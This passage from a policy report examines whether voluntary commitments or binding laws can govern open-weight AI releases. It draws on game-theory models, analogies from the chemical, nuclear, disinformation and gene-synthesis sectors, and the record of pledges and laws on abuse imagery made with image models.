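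Most developers who adapt open models do harmless or useful work. AI Singapore, a national research programme, worked with Alibaba to build a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Qwen. The Chinese screen manufacturer BOE adapted domestic open models to find defects on its production lines. Asking every such developer to publish a safety framework would burden thousands of people for little benefit. Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded text models, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open-weight models would fit few of them.

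Limiting commitments to frontier developers is sensible, but a developer's size and skill are poor guides to how dangerous a derivative model is. Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes little money or expertise, and the result keeps most of the abilities that Z.ai paid to develop. Whoever does this has usually signed no commitments and may be anonymous. This is another reason to place the main duty on the original developer, who can test an altered version of the model before releasing the original, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

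A developer can also pass on duties through its licence. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3 requires some businesses that offer the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that larger products must display its branding. Moonshot could use such agreements to require monitoring for misuse, but the reported conditions are commercial and do not apply to people who use the model only internally.

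### Hosting platforms and model services

A hosting platform has more practical control over altered models than their original developer does, because it can remove them from the place where most people look. Hugging Face bans malicious and illegal material under its own content policy, and its staff can restrict or remove a model. In June 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTube presenter had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. GitHub allows code that both security researchers and attackers could use, but prohibits using its site to support an actual attack.

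These policies are also voluntary, and they focus on clearly harmful purposes. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without safeguards, so it apparently does not treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. There is a case for that approach, since such models have legitimate uses and a platform cannot easily know what a downloader intends. Misuse is a more serious problem for platforms that specialise in image models, because some of those models are obviously intended for abuse.

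Platforms can also check files automatically. Guardian, a security tool that works with Hugging Face, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, according to Özcan and colleagues. It looks for hidden code and back doors that might harm the person who downloads a model. Checking whether a model could help that person harm others is harder and more expensive, because someone has to run the model and judge its answers.

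None of the three sets of commitments in the table requires platforms to check the models they host, and Hugging Face signed none of them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, signed the first two, but they concern the models a company develops or deploys. Even if Hugging Face adopted strict rules, developers could release models on other platforms. Xinhua reports that Chinese platforms such as AtomGit have more than 11 million registered users.

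Companies that host the largest open models also have some control over how they are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who use it will do so through a hosting company. According to People's Daily, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Hosting companies can filter requests and block accounts, and a casual fraudster may not bother to rent hardware to avoid these controls.

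### An illustration of incomplete coverage

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why a few developers outside an agreement can matter so much.

Suppose ten developers could each release an unprotected model with some dangerous ability. If each independently refrains with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each refrains with probability 0.99, the chance rises to about 90%. If a law stops eight of them from releasing such a model, but the two outside it each refrain with probability 0.5, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

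| Situation | Chance that nobody releases the model |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, each refraining with probability 0.9 | 35% |
| Ten developers, each refraining with probability 0.99 | 90% |
| Eight bound by law, two refraining with probability 0.5 | 25% |
| The same ten without the law: eight at 0.9, two at 0.5 | 11% |

The first and third rows do not show that promises work better than law, because the two outsiders are less careful in the third row than anyone is in the first. The last row gives a fairer comparison, in which the same law raises the chance from 11% to 25%. The law cannot raise it above 25%, however strictly it binds the other eight. The same limit applies to a voluntary agreement that the two outsiders refuse to join.

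This result depends heavily on the assumption that developers act independently, but they watch each other and respond to the same events. If all ten always made the same choice, a probability of 0.9 for each would give a 90% chance that all refrained, compared with 35% under independence. If their lapses never coincided, so that one developer or another always gave way, the chance could fall to zero. Independence matters much less when each developer is very reliable. At 0.99 each, the chance that all refrain is between 90% and 99%, however their choices are related.

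Real developers probably do influence each other, toward both restraint and release. A government ban or a frightening incident could make several hold back at once, while commercial pressure could make several release together. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to run the model on their own hardware and spread it further than Moonshot could. Other developers with too few chips have the same incentive, and one release makes the next easier to justify.

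The calculation also treats release as a single decision, but developers make that decision again with each new model. If ten developers each refrain from release with probability 0.99 in every generation, the chance that none of them releases a model in five generations is about 60%. The calculation counts even one release as a complete failure, although a model does less damage if it is released late or has limited dangerous abilities.

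### How much time covering the leaders buys

The least realistic assumption is that all developers are equally capable. If the developers bound by a rule are ahead of the others, the rule can delay the spread of a dangerous ability even if it cannot prevent it. This is the best argument for commitments and laws that cover only a few leading companies. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

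Based on the measured gap, the delay for cyberattacks is at most about four to seven months. A rule achieves the full delay only if it stops a company from publishing a model as good as the best closed one. Stopping an American company from publishing a model no better than Moonshot's latest would cause no delay, because attackers could download the Chinese model instead. Each new ability reaches the public several months late, but delaying one does not add to the delay of the next.

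A few months' head start can still be valuable. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available about five months later. But users are not protected until they install the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

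Some security agencies already doubt that the delay can keep these abilities from criminals. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer think the abilities can be limited to benign users. Defenders gain from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

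## What theory and other industries show about voluntary and binding rules

AI developers compete with each other, and several of the most important ones have signed no voluntary commitments. Researchers have long studied whether such commitments can restrain companies in this position, and other industries have tried them for decades.

### The commitment game

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between companies to dominate a field with AI. At each step, a company either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow the company down, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys everything the company has gained.

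Suppose two companies are racing. A careful company needs 100 steps to finish, each costing it 1. A careless company spends nothing on safety and works 1.5 times as fast. At each step, the two share sales worth 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000, which they split if they tie. Carelessness carries a 60% chance of disaster.

Two careful companies each win half the prize, or 50 per step. Each also earns 2 in sales and spends 1 on precautions, for a total of 51. Two careless companies finish sooner, which raises each company's average to 77 per step, but each keeps its earnings only 40% of the time, so it can expect 30.8 per step. The table shows what one company can expect per step in each situation.

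| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is careless | 61 | 30.8 |

Carelessness pays better whatever the rival does. Both companies are therefore careless and get 30.8, although both would prefer 51.

A promise alone doesn't solve this problem, because a company that promises to be careful and then cheats gets 61 instead of 51. A penalty of more than 10 per step removes the temptation. In the model, companies can choose whether to sign a commitment. Other companies or an institution can punish signatories that break it, but companies that never signed face no penalty.

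A company still needs a reason to sign. Suppose each company will be careful only if its rival signs too. If either refuses, both are careless and each can expect a payoff of 30.8. If both sign and the penalty is large enough, each can expect 51, so signing is worthwhile. But if the chance of disaster is only 10%, two careless companies can expect 69.3 each, and neither wants to sign.

| Chance of disaster | No rule | Precautions compulsory for all | Commitment with penalties |
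|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.3 | 51 | 69.3 |
| 60% | 30.8 | 51 | 51 |

The commitment does as well as the better alternative in both rows. A rule that punishes all risk-taking also punishes risks worth taking, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title. A law could match the commitment if it applied only when the danger was high, but regulators would have to know how high it was. Han and colleagues point to the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change.

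The result depends on the model's assumption that the careless company loses its own winnings in a disaster but nobody outside the race is hurt. When people misuse an open-weight AI model, most of the harm falls on outsiders. In the 10% row, the two companies together earn 36.6 more per step by being careless than by taking precautions. If their carelessness does more than 36.6 of expected damage per step to other people, compulsory precautions are better for society, but neither company would take them voluntarily.

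The commitments in the model are voluntary only in that companies choose whether to join. Once they join, they face penalties, which the American, British and European pledges to date do not impose. The model is therefore better evidence about enforceable agreements than about those pledges.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, as public trust in it fell after disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The industry's main trade association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what procedures to have but not how much to cut pollution. One of the association's board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it. Companies assessed their own progress,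 and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each facility with others of similar size making similar products to distinguish badly run factories from those that were merely large or in a more polluting business.

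Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the rate of improvement rose after 1990 only among companies outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members. They also describe how a common code can work as a "smoke screen" that protects bad companies from pressure by making them look the same as good ones.

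The study covers one kind of pollution, and members may have improved more in other ways, such as preventing accidents. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reviewed several industries' safety schemes after the 2010 spill, cites a more favourable analysis, according to which executives of leading companies successfully pressed laggards to comply. The industry evidently thought the original design too weak. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

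### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its design is much stronger than Responsible Care's. The National Commission describes how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 companies ran all 104 American reactors.

1. About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, examined each site every two years. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two on site.
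2. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown.
3. Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
4. The operators' mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-run plants less. A company that left INPO would have risked losing its cover.
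5. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

These powers worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and kept returning. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then condemned the company's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

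Over three decades, collective radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO's contribution is hard to tell because every operator belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and because the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. But Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could force change at a company that resisted it.

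Ellis, INPO's former chief executive, doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he writes that nuclear operators had the advantages of a single transforming crisis, nearly identical technology, few secrets to protect from each other, and little competition, because they served different regions.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine new companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers who have not seen the benefits of INPO tend to regard it as more red tape. Open-weight AI also has many newcomers, and it has not had an accident like Three Mile Island that might persuade them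 of the benefits of self-regulation.

### Online disinformation: a pledge that became part of a law

The European Union's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary pledge by online platforms. The signatories strengthened it in 2022. X, then called Twitter, left in May 2023 and had not rejoined when Daily Tribune (2025) reported that 42 signatories had committed to the latest version.

Since July 2025, the code has been part of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have chosen. If the auditors find problems, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations. The European Commission also uses the code as a benchmark to judge whether a platform is meeting its legal duty to reduce risks. A platform that does not join must show that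 its own measures work at least as well.

Just before this change, the platforms withdrew from many of their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares what they signed in 2022 and January 2025. The average service accepted 77 of the 132 available measures in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%. Support for fact-checkers fell by 64%. LinkedIn dropped it entirely, saying it was out of proportion to its risks, although LinkedIn rated the risk of election misinformation as high in its own assessment. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking commitments only on condition that similar platforms did the same.

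The code's wording had barely changed, according to its Transparency Centre, so the new legal consequences are a likely reason for the withdrawals. Politics probably mattered too, since a new American administration hostile to European content rules took office that month. The 31% figure also gives every measure equal weight. Google and TikTok dropped their political advertising commitments partly because they no longer accepted political adverts.

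Many of the abandoned promises had achieved little, although a defender of voluntary rules could take their loss as evidence that legal force makes companies promise less. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, reports in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before withdrawing from them. These platforms may only have stopped promising things they had never intended to do.

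Adding audits does not fix a code that measures the wrong things. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, objects that the code never defined success. Platforms report how many posts they labelled or accounts they banned, but these counts do not show whether disinformation reached fewer people.

The law still binds platforms that avoid the code. In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) covered the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) described enforcement as "in full swing" by December.

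### Gene synthesis: a check before each delivery

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of open release. A customer could order parts of a dangerous virus, and the company cannot recall DNA it has shipped. In 2009 several leading providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and to check who their customers are. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world market.

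The remaining providers can sell to customers whom members turn away, and they save the money that members spend on careful screening. Members' screening can also fail. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. The researchers knew how screening worked and deliberately tried to evade it, as a determined attacker would, so the result does not mean that screening misses 95% of ordinary dangerous orders.

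A US government framework published in 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy only from providers that screened their orders. This gave providers a commercial reason to screen but did not legally require all of them to do so. The framework depended on the administration in office, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a DNA provider can refuse a suspicious customer and still serve everyone else.

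### How binding rules fail

Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed research on how mandatory and voluntary pressures affect companies' environmental behaviour. The evidence favours mandatory rules as the more reliable way to reduce environmental damage, with voluntary programmes more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. The National Commission reached a similar view of self-policing, citing a voluntary American programme that from 2004 left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices.

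Binding rules have their own weaknesses, including a shortage of competent inspectors. The National Commission thought that government inspectors of offshore drilling were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise, partly because companies pay much more. INPO avoids this problem by matching industry salaries. Enforcement can also weaken when political priorities change. Camacho reports that the NRC planned to reduce inspections of power plants after the White House instructed it to shift resources from oversight to licensing. Its chair justified many of the changes by citing the industry's safety culture, which INPO does much to maintain. If new companies stay out of INPO while the NRC inspects less, the public loses some of the protection that each was supposed to provide when the other failed.

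Legal rules can also encourage companies to meet specific requirements without improving safety overall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks whether plants comply with specific federal standards, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations judges overall performance and deliberately avoids checklists. An AI law that required safety tests could have the same weakness if it let developers test models only while they still refuse harmful requests.

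Lawmakers tend to write rules for the last disaster. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, and government and industry made tankers safer. But they did too little to apply the same lessons to deep-water drilling, which caused the next great American oil spill in 2010. Rules based on what AI models can do today could become outdated much faster.

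Strict rules can nevertheless work well when they require approval before a dangerous activity begins. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a certification system that covers design, materials, construction and testing. The system gives safety officials authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy had lost no certified submarine by the time the National Commission reported. However, the Navy commands its own fleet, so it never had to apply the rules to outsiders who refused to join.

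### What successful schemes have in common

The cases suggest five conditions under which self-regulation is likely to work.

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | EU disinformation code | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No, about 1,500 | Yes, 26 operators around 2010 | Yes, among the largest platforms | No, dozens of providers |
| One company's failure hurts all | Yes, through public opinion | Yes, very strongly | Weakly | Partly |
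| Outside inspection | No | Yes, every two years | Yearly audits since 2025 | Not for all providers |
| Costly to be expelled or leave | No | Yes, insurance is at risk | Not before 2025 | Only where buyers insist on screening |
| Credible threat of law | Not tied to the code | Yes, from the NRC | Yes, since the link to the Act | Varies by country |

Open release meets the first condition only in part, because there are few leading developers but many people who alter their models. Even the leading developers work under rival governments, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break competition law. King and Lenox note that such laws limited how far the chemical association could punish its members.

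AI developers are less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear plant operators are. A serious attack using one open-weight model might lead governments to restrict all of them, so their developers share an interest in preventing one. But companies that sell only closed models might gain customers from such restrictions, and investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used. Even a strong common interest does not guarantee cooperation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when a failure harms the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave prevention to others.

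Inspection is in some ways easier for open-weight models than for chemical plants or closed models. Anyone can download the weights and test them without the developer's permission, so a company that publishes a dangerous model cannot hide it for long. But these tests come too late to prevent the release. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, could spend years trying to correct problems at the Peach Bottom plant because most of a plant's failings do not cause a disaster, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could eventually shut the plant down. An AI developer's first serious failing may be the release itself, and nobody can shut down the copies that others have downloaded. An inspector of open models would therefore need access before release and the power to delay it.

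A penalty that comes after publication can still deter a company, even though it cannot undo the harm. In the commitment game, a company keeps its promise if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. This deters only those with something to lose, such as an established developer with customers and investors. An anonymous person who strips a model's safeguards has little reason to fear expulsion from an industry body.

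Expulsion from such a body would do little harm at present, even to an established developer. INPO's membership is valuable because insurers care about it. Insurers, business customers or hosting platforms could create similar pressure by refusing to deal with developers who don't submit to inspection. The federal framework for gene synthesis used research funding to apply this kind of pressure. It would be weakest on developers who give their models away and sell little in the countries that apply it.

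The threat of law is the condition governments can change most directly. King and Lenox describe the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" behind INPO, borrowing the phrase from the political scientist Joseph Rees. Courts can apply some of the same pressure without a new statute. Wildeford notes that voluntary commitments can help establish what counts as good practice in an industry, and that people harmed by a company that ignored good practice may be able to sue it for negligence. A developer that made no commitments could therefore still face a claim, if the court had jurisdiction over it and the victim could trace the harm to its model.

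## Sexual abuse imagery: promises followed by law

Image models allow a more direct comparison than chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which are only analogies for open release. Developers published the weights, people used them to cause measurable harm, companies made promises about that harm, and governments then passed laws.

### How people came to misuse downloadable image models

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Hobbyists soon began fine-tuning it to imitate an artist's style or a person's face and sharing the results on hosting platforms. Much of this was harmless, but some people made sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and others made child sexual abuse material.

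Offenders know that nobody monitors a downloaded model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to search for child sexual abuse material and have it removed. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders still prefer open models for making such material. IWF analysts saw offenders warn each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the operator might identify them. Some forums ban members who try these services. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts counted 202 altered models, some of which generated likenesses of children whose abuse the IWF already knew about. Strangers can keep producing new images of these survivors, some of them now adults, that show abuse that never took place.

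Part of the problem began with the training data, before anyone released a model. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion web images that Stability AI and others had used for training. He found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. He cautioned that such a small share of the data did not necessarily have much effect on what the models could produce. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it within days and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Models already trained on the old list stayed in circulation.

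*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, provides the best count of models made to depict real people. It found 34,439 models on Civitai, a hosting platform that specialises in image models, that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity. These models were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were effectively private individuals, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face that the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

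These figures do not measure abuse directly. A model of an actor can produce an ordinary portrait, and only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy". But makers had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. Each downloaded model can also produce any number of images. The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models would produce.

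### What companies promised in 2024

In April 2024 two American non-profits, the child-protection group Thorn and All Tech Is Human, published child-safety principles for generative AI. Ten companies signed at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep abuse images out of their training data, to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, to keep models made for abuse off their platforms, and to publish their progress.

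These principles suit open release much better than the White House commitments of 2023. They attach a condition to release itself and cover hosting as well as development, so signatories still have commitments to keep once copies of a model are circulating. The signatories were also unusually relevant, because they included the developer of the best-known open image model and the platform with the most altered versions of it. But two important companies, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, did not sign at the launch. Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released its open image model Flux four months later.

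There was no penalty for breaking the principles, and no independent auditor. They also included tests that companies could not always run legally, since a developer that checks whether its model will produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model does. Companies therefore needed a change in the law before they could fully keep this voluntary promise, and Britain has since moved to let approved bodies, such as the IWF, test models for this purpose.

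In September 2024, the White House announced the second set of promises, which concerned sexual images made or shared without consent, including images of adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to choose training data responsibly and to test their models for this misuse. They also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, which collects web pages that many developers train on, joined only the promise to choose data responsibly. The payment services Cash App and Square promised to curb payments to businesses that profit from such images.

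None of the five developers made the open image models that people were adapting to depict real women. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models Hawkins and colleagues studied, were not among them. The promises on adult images therefore missed the most relevant developers, a problem that the child-safety principles had partly avoided. The administration that obtained the promises on adult images left office four months later.

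### What developers and platforms did afterwards

Some developers of image models became more careful, but the clearest changes have little connection with the pledges. Stability AI had already filtered explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, though many users stayed with the older version. Two companies that had signed neither pledge also acted. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had helped develop, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Black Forest Labs reported in 2025 that it had filtered sexual content from the training data of a new open model and worked with the IWF to exclude known abuse images.

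Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also achieved little, because another account had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper some months later, people were downloading the model from the site more than three million times a month.

Civitai offers a better test, because it signed the child-safety principles and reported on them. By the time of the Oxford study, it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site that were designed to produce realistic pictures of children, but they found tens of thousands of models of adults, which the principles did not cover. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of these in December 2024.

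Civitai kept one kind of model out and let another multiply, which suggests that a hosting platform can enforce a rule when it chooses to. This is weaker evidence that the promise made the difference, because Civitai also had much stronger legal reasons to act in the first case. Hosting child abuse material was already a serious crime, while hosting a model of an adult actor broke few laws.

The wording of a platform's rules may matter too. Hugging Face banned content that depicts people without their consent. Civitai's rules mainly barred sexual images displayed on the site, so a maker could comply by advertising a model with innocent pictures. Among the popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, about 4% of those on Hugging Face depicted real people, compared with about 18% on Civitai. However, the two sites attract different users, and the researchers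 selected models from each in slightly different ways. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 such models, which suggests it mostly waited for complaints.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai changed its policy on adults in May 2025, when it banned all models of real people. It had signed the child-safety principles more than a year earlier. In the same month as the ban, President Trump signed a federal law on intimate images, and Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because of the sexual content on the site.

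These dates alone are not enough to separate the law's effect from the payment company's. The 2024 pledges are the least likely cause, because Civitai had not signed the one about adults and the one it had signed did not cover adults. The loss of card payments threatened the site's income immediately, while the new law gave platforms a year to prepare and did not forbid models.

Payment pressure partly overlaps with voluntary commitments, since Cash App and Square had promised to apply it. Visa and Mastercard, whose rules matter far more to websites, had not joined that pledge. The pressure also works better on platforms than on the people who make the models. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that the makers of celebrity models on Civitai had received tips worth about $1,500 in total. Most of them were evidently not doing it for money, so they had little income to lose.

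The ban removed the models from the place where most people looked for them, but some soon reappeared. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to another hosting platform, about a seventh of the number on Civitai at the end of 2024. This figure understates how many survived, because nobody can count the copies on private computers. It still suggests that casual users could easily find far fewer models than before, which is more than any of the pledges had achieved for adults.

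### What the new laws cover

Four measures now bear on this harm, and they differ in whether they apply to pictures, to services or to the model itself.

| Measure | What it forbids or requires | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force, with platform duties since May 2026 | None on the model, only on pictures that people publish |
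| British offence on image generators | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying AI tools made for child abuse imagery | Passed in 2026 | Direct, if someone made or adapted the model for that purpose |
| EU AI Act ban | Bans supplying or using AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Direct for purpose-built systems, uncertain for general models |
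| Revised EU directive on child sexual abuse | Makes it a crime to design, adapt or supply AI systems built for child abuse material | Agreed in June 2026; countries get three years after adoption | Similar to the British offence |

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether real or AI-made, faces up to two years in prison. For images of children, the maximum is three years. Platforms that mainly carry users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply. Civil liberties groups objected that the short deadline and the lack of a penalty for false requests would lead platforms to delete lawful material.

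The Act does not prohibit publishing a model, or making an image and keeping it. Other federal laws fill only part of this gap. The IWF noted in March 2026 that no federal law explicitly made it a crime to build an AI tool for child abuse imagery. It also noted that one district court had held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made images.

Britain went further by making the models used to produce this imagery illegal themselves. The government announced the measure in February 2025, with a maximum sentence of five years, and the House of Lords was still considering the bill in March 2026. By October it was illegal to adapt or distribute such models, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

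Because the offence includes possession, it can still apply after copies have spread. Police who find an altered model on a suspect's computer can bring a charge without proving that the suspect made a particular image with it. But the offence covers only tools that someone made or adapted for abuse, so a company that publishes a general image model commits no offence when a stranger adapts it. The law therefore gives developers no new reason to make their models harder to adapt. The IWF wants developers to have a legal duty to build models that people cannot use to make abuse imagery. That duty would be very hard to meet for any model whose weights are public.

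**The European ban.** The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mainly simplifies the AI Act, also added two prohibitions to it. They were not in the European Commission's original proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), national governments introduced them in March 2026 with "nudifier" apps in mind. Two months earlier, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had caused an international outcry by generating thousands of nude images of people, including minors. Grok is a closed service, and X responded by blocking the feature. The ban is easier to apply to services like Grok than to downloaded files.

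Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce the forbidden images. It also does so if all of the following are true:

1. The forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features.
2. A user can produce them without significant technical modification.
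3. The system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them and correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second condition is crucial for open models. If fine-tuning counts as significant modification, the developer of a general image model is safe, however easily other people can adapt it. If not, the developer must meet the third condition, which it can hardly do for copies on other people's machines. Fine-tuning an image model could be considered insignificant because it takes little time, money or skill, or significant because it can completely change what the model does. Draft guidelines may settle the question. The Commission is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

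The ban mostly does not cover private individuals, because the AI Act regulates companies and others who supply AI commercially or use it professionally. It does not apply to someone who makes images at home, and it may not apply to a hobbyist who gives a model away. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

**European criminal law.** Two EU directives target individuals. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries, by June 2027, to punish people who make and publish sexual deepfakes. Negotiators agreed on the second, a revised directive on child sexual abuse, on 22 June 2026. The IWF (2026) welcomed it because it would make supplying purpose-built AI systems a crime throughout the EU. Governments would have three years after formal adoption to change their national law (The Brussels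 Times, *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*, 2026), so in some countries the crime may not exist until 2029 or later.

European law has also interrupted voluntary work. For about three months in 2026, companies had no clear legal basis for scanning private messages for abuse material. Such scanning requires an exemption from EU privacy rules, and that exemption lapsed on 3 April after the European Parliament voted against extending it, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* records. In July the Council approved rules that restored it until April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

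### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement so far has relied on older laws and targeted websites or users. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites in August 2024 under existing state and federal law, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in a Danish-led operation against a group that shared AI-made child abuse images. Europol said a lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation harder.

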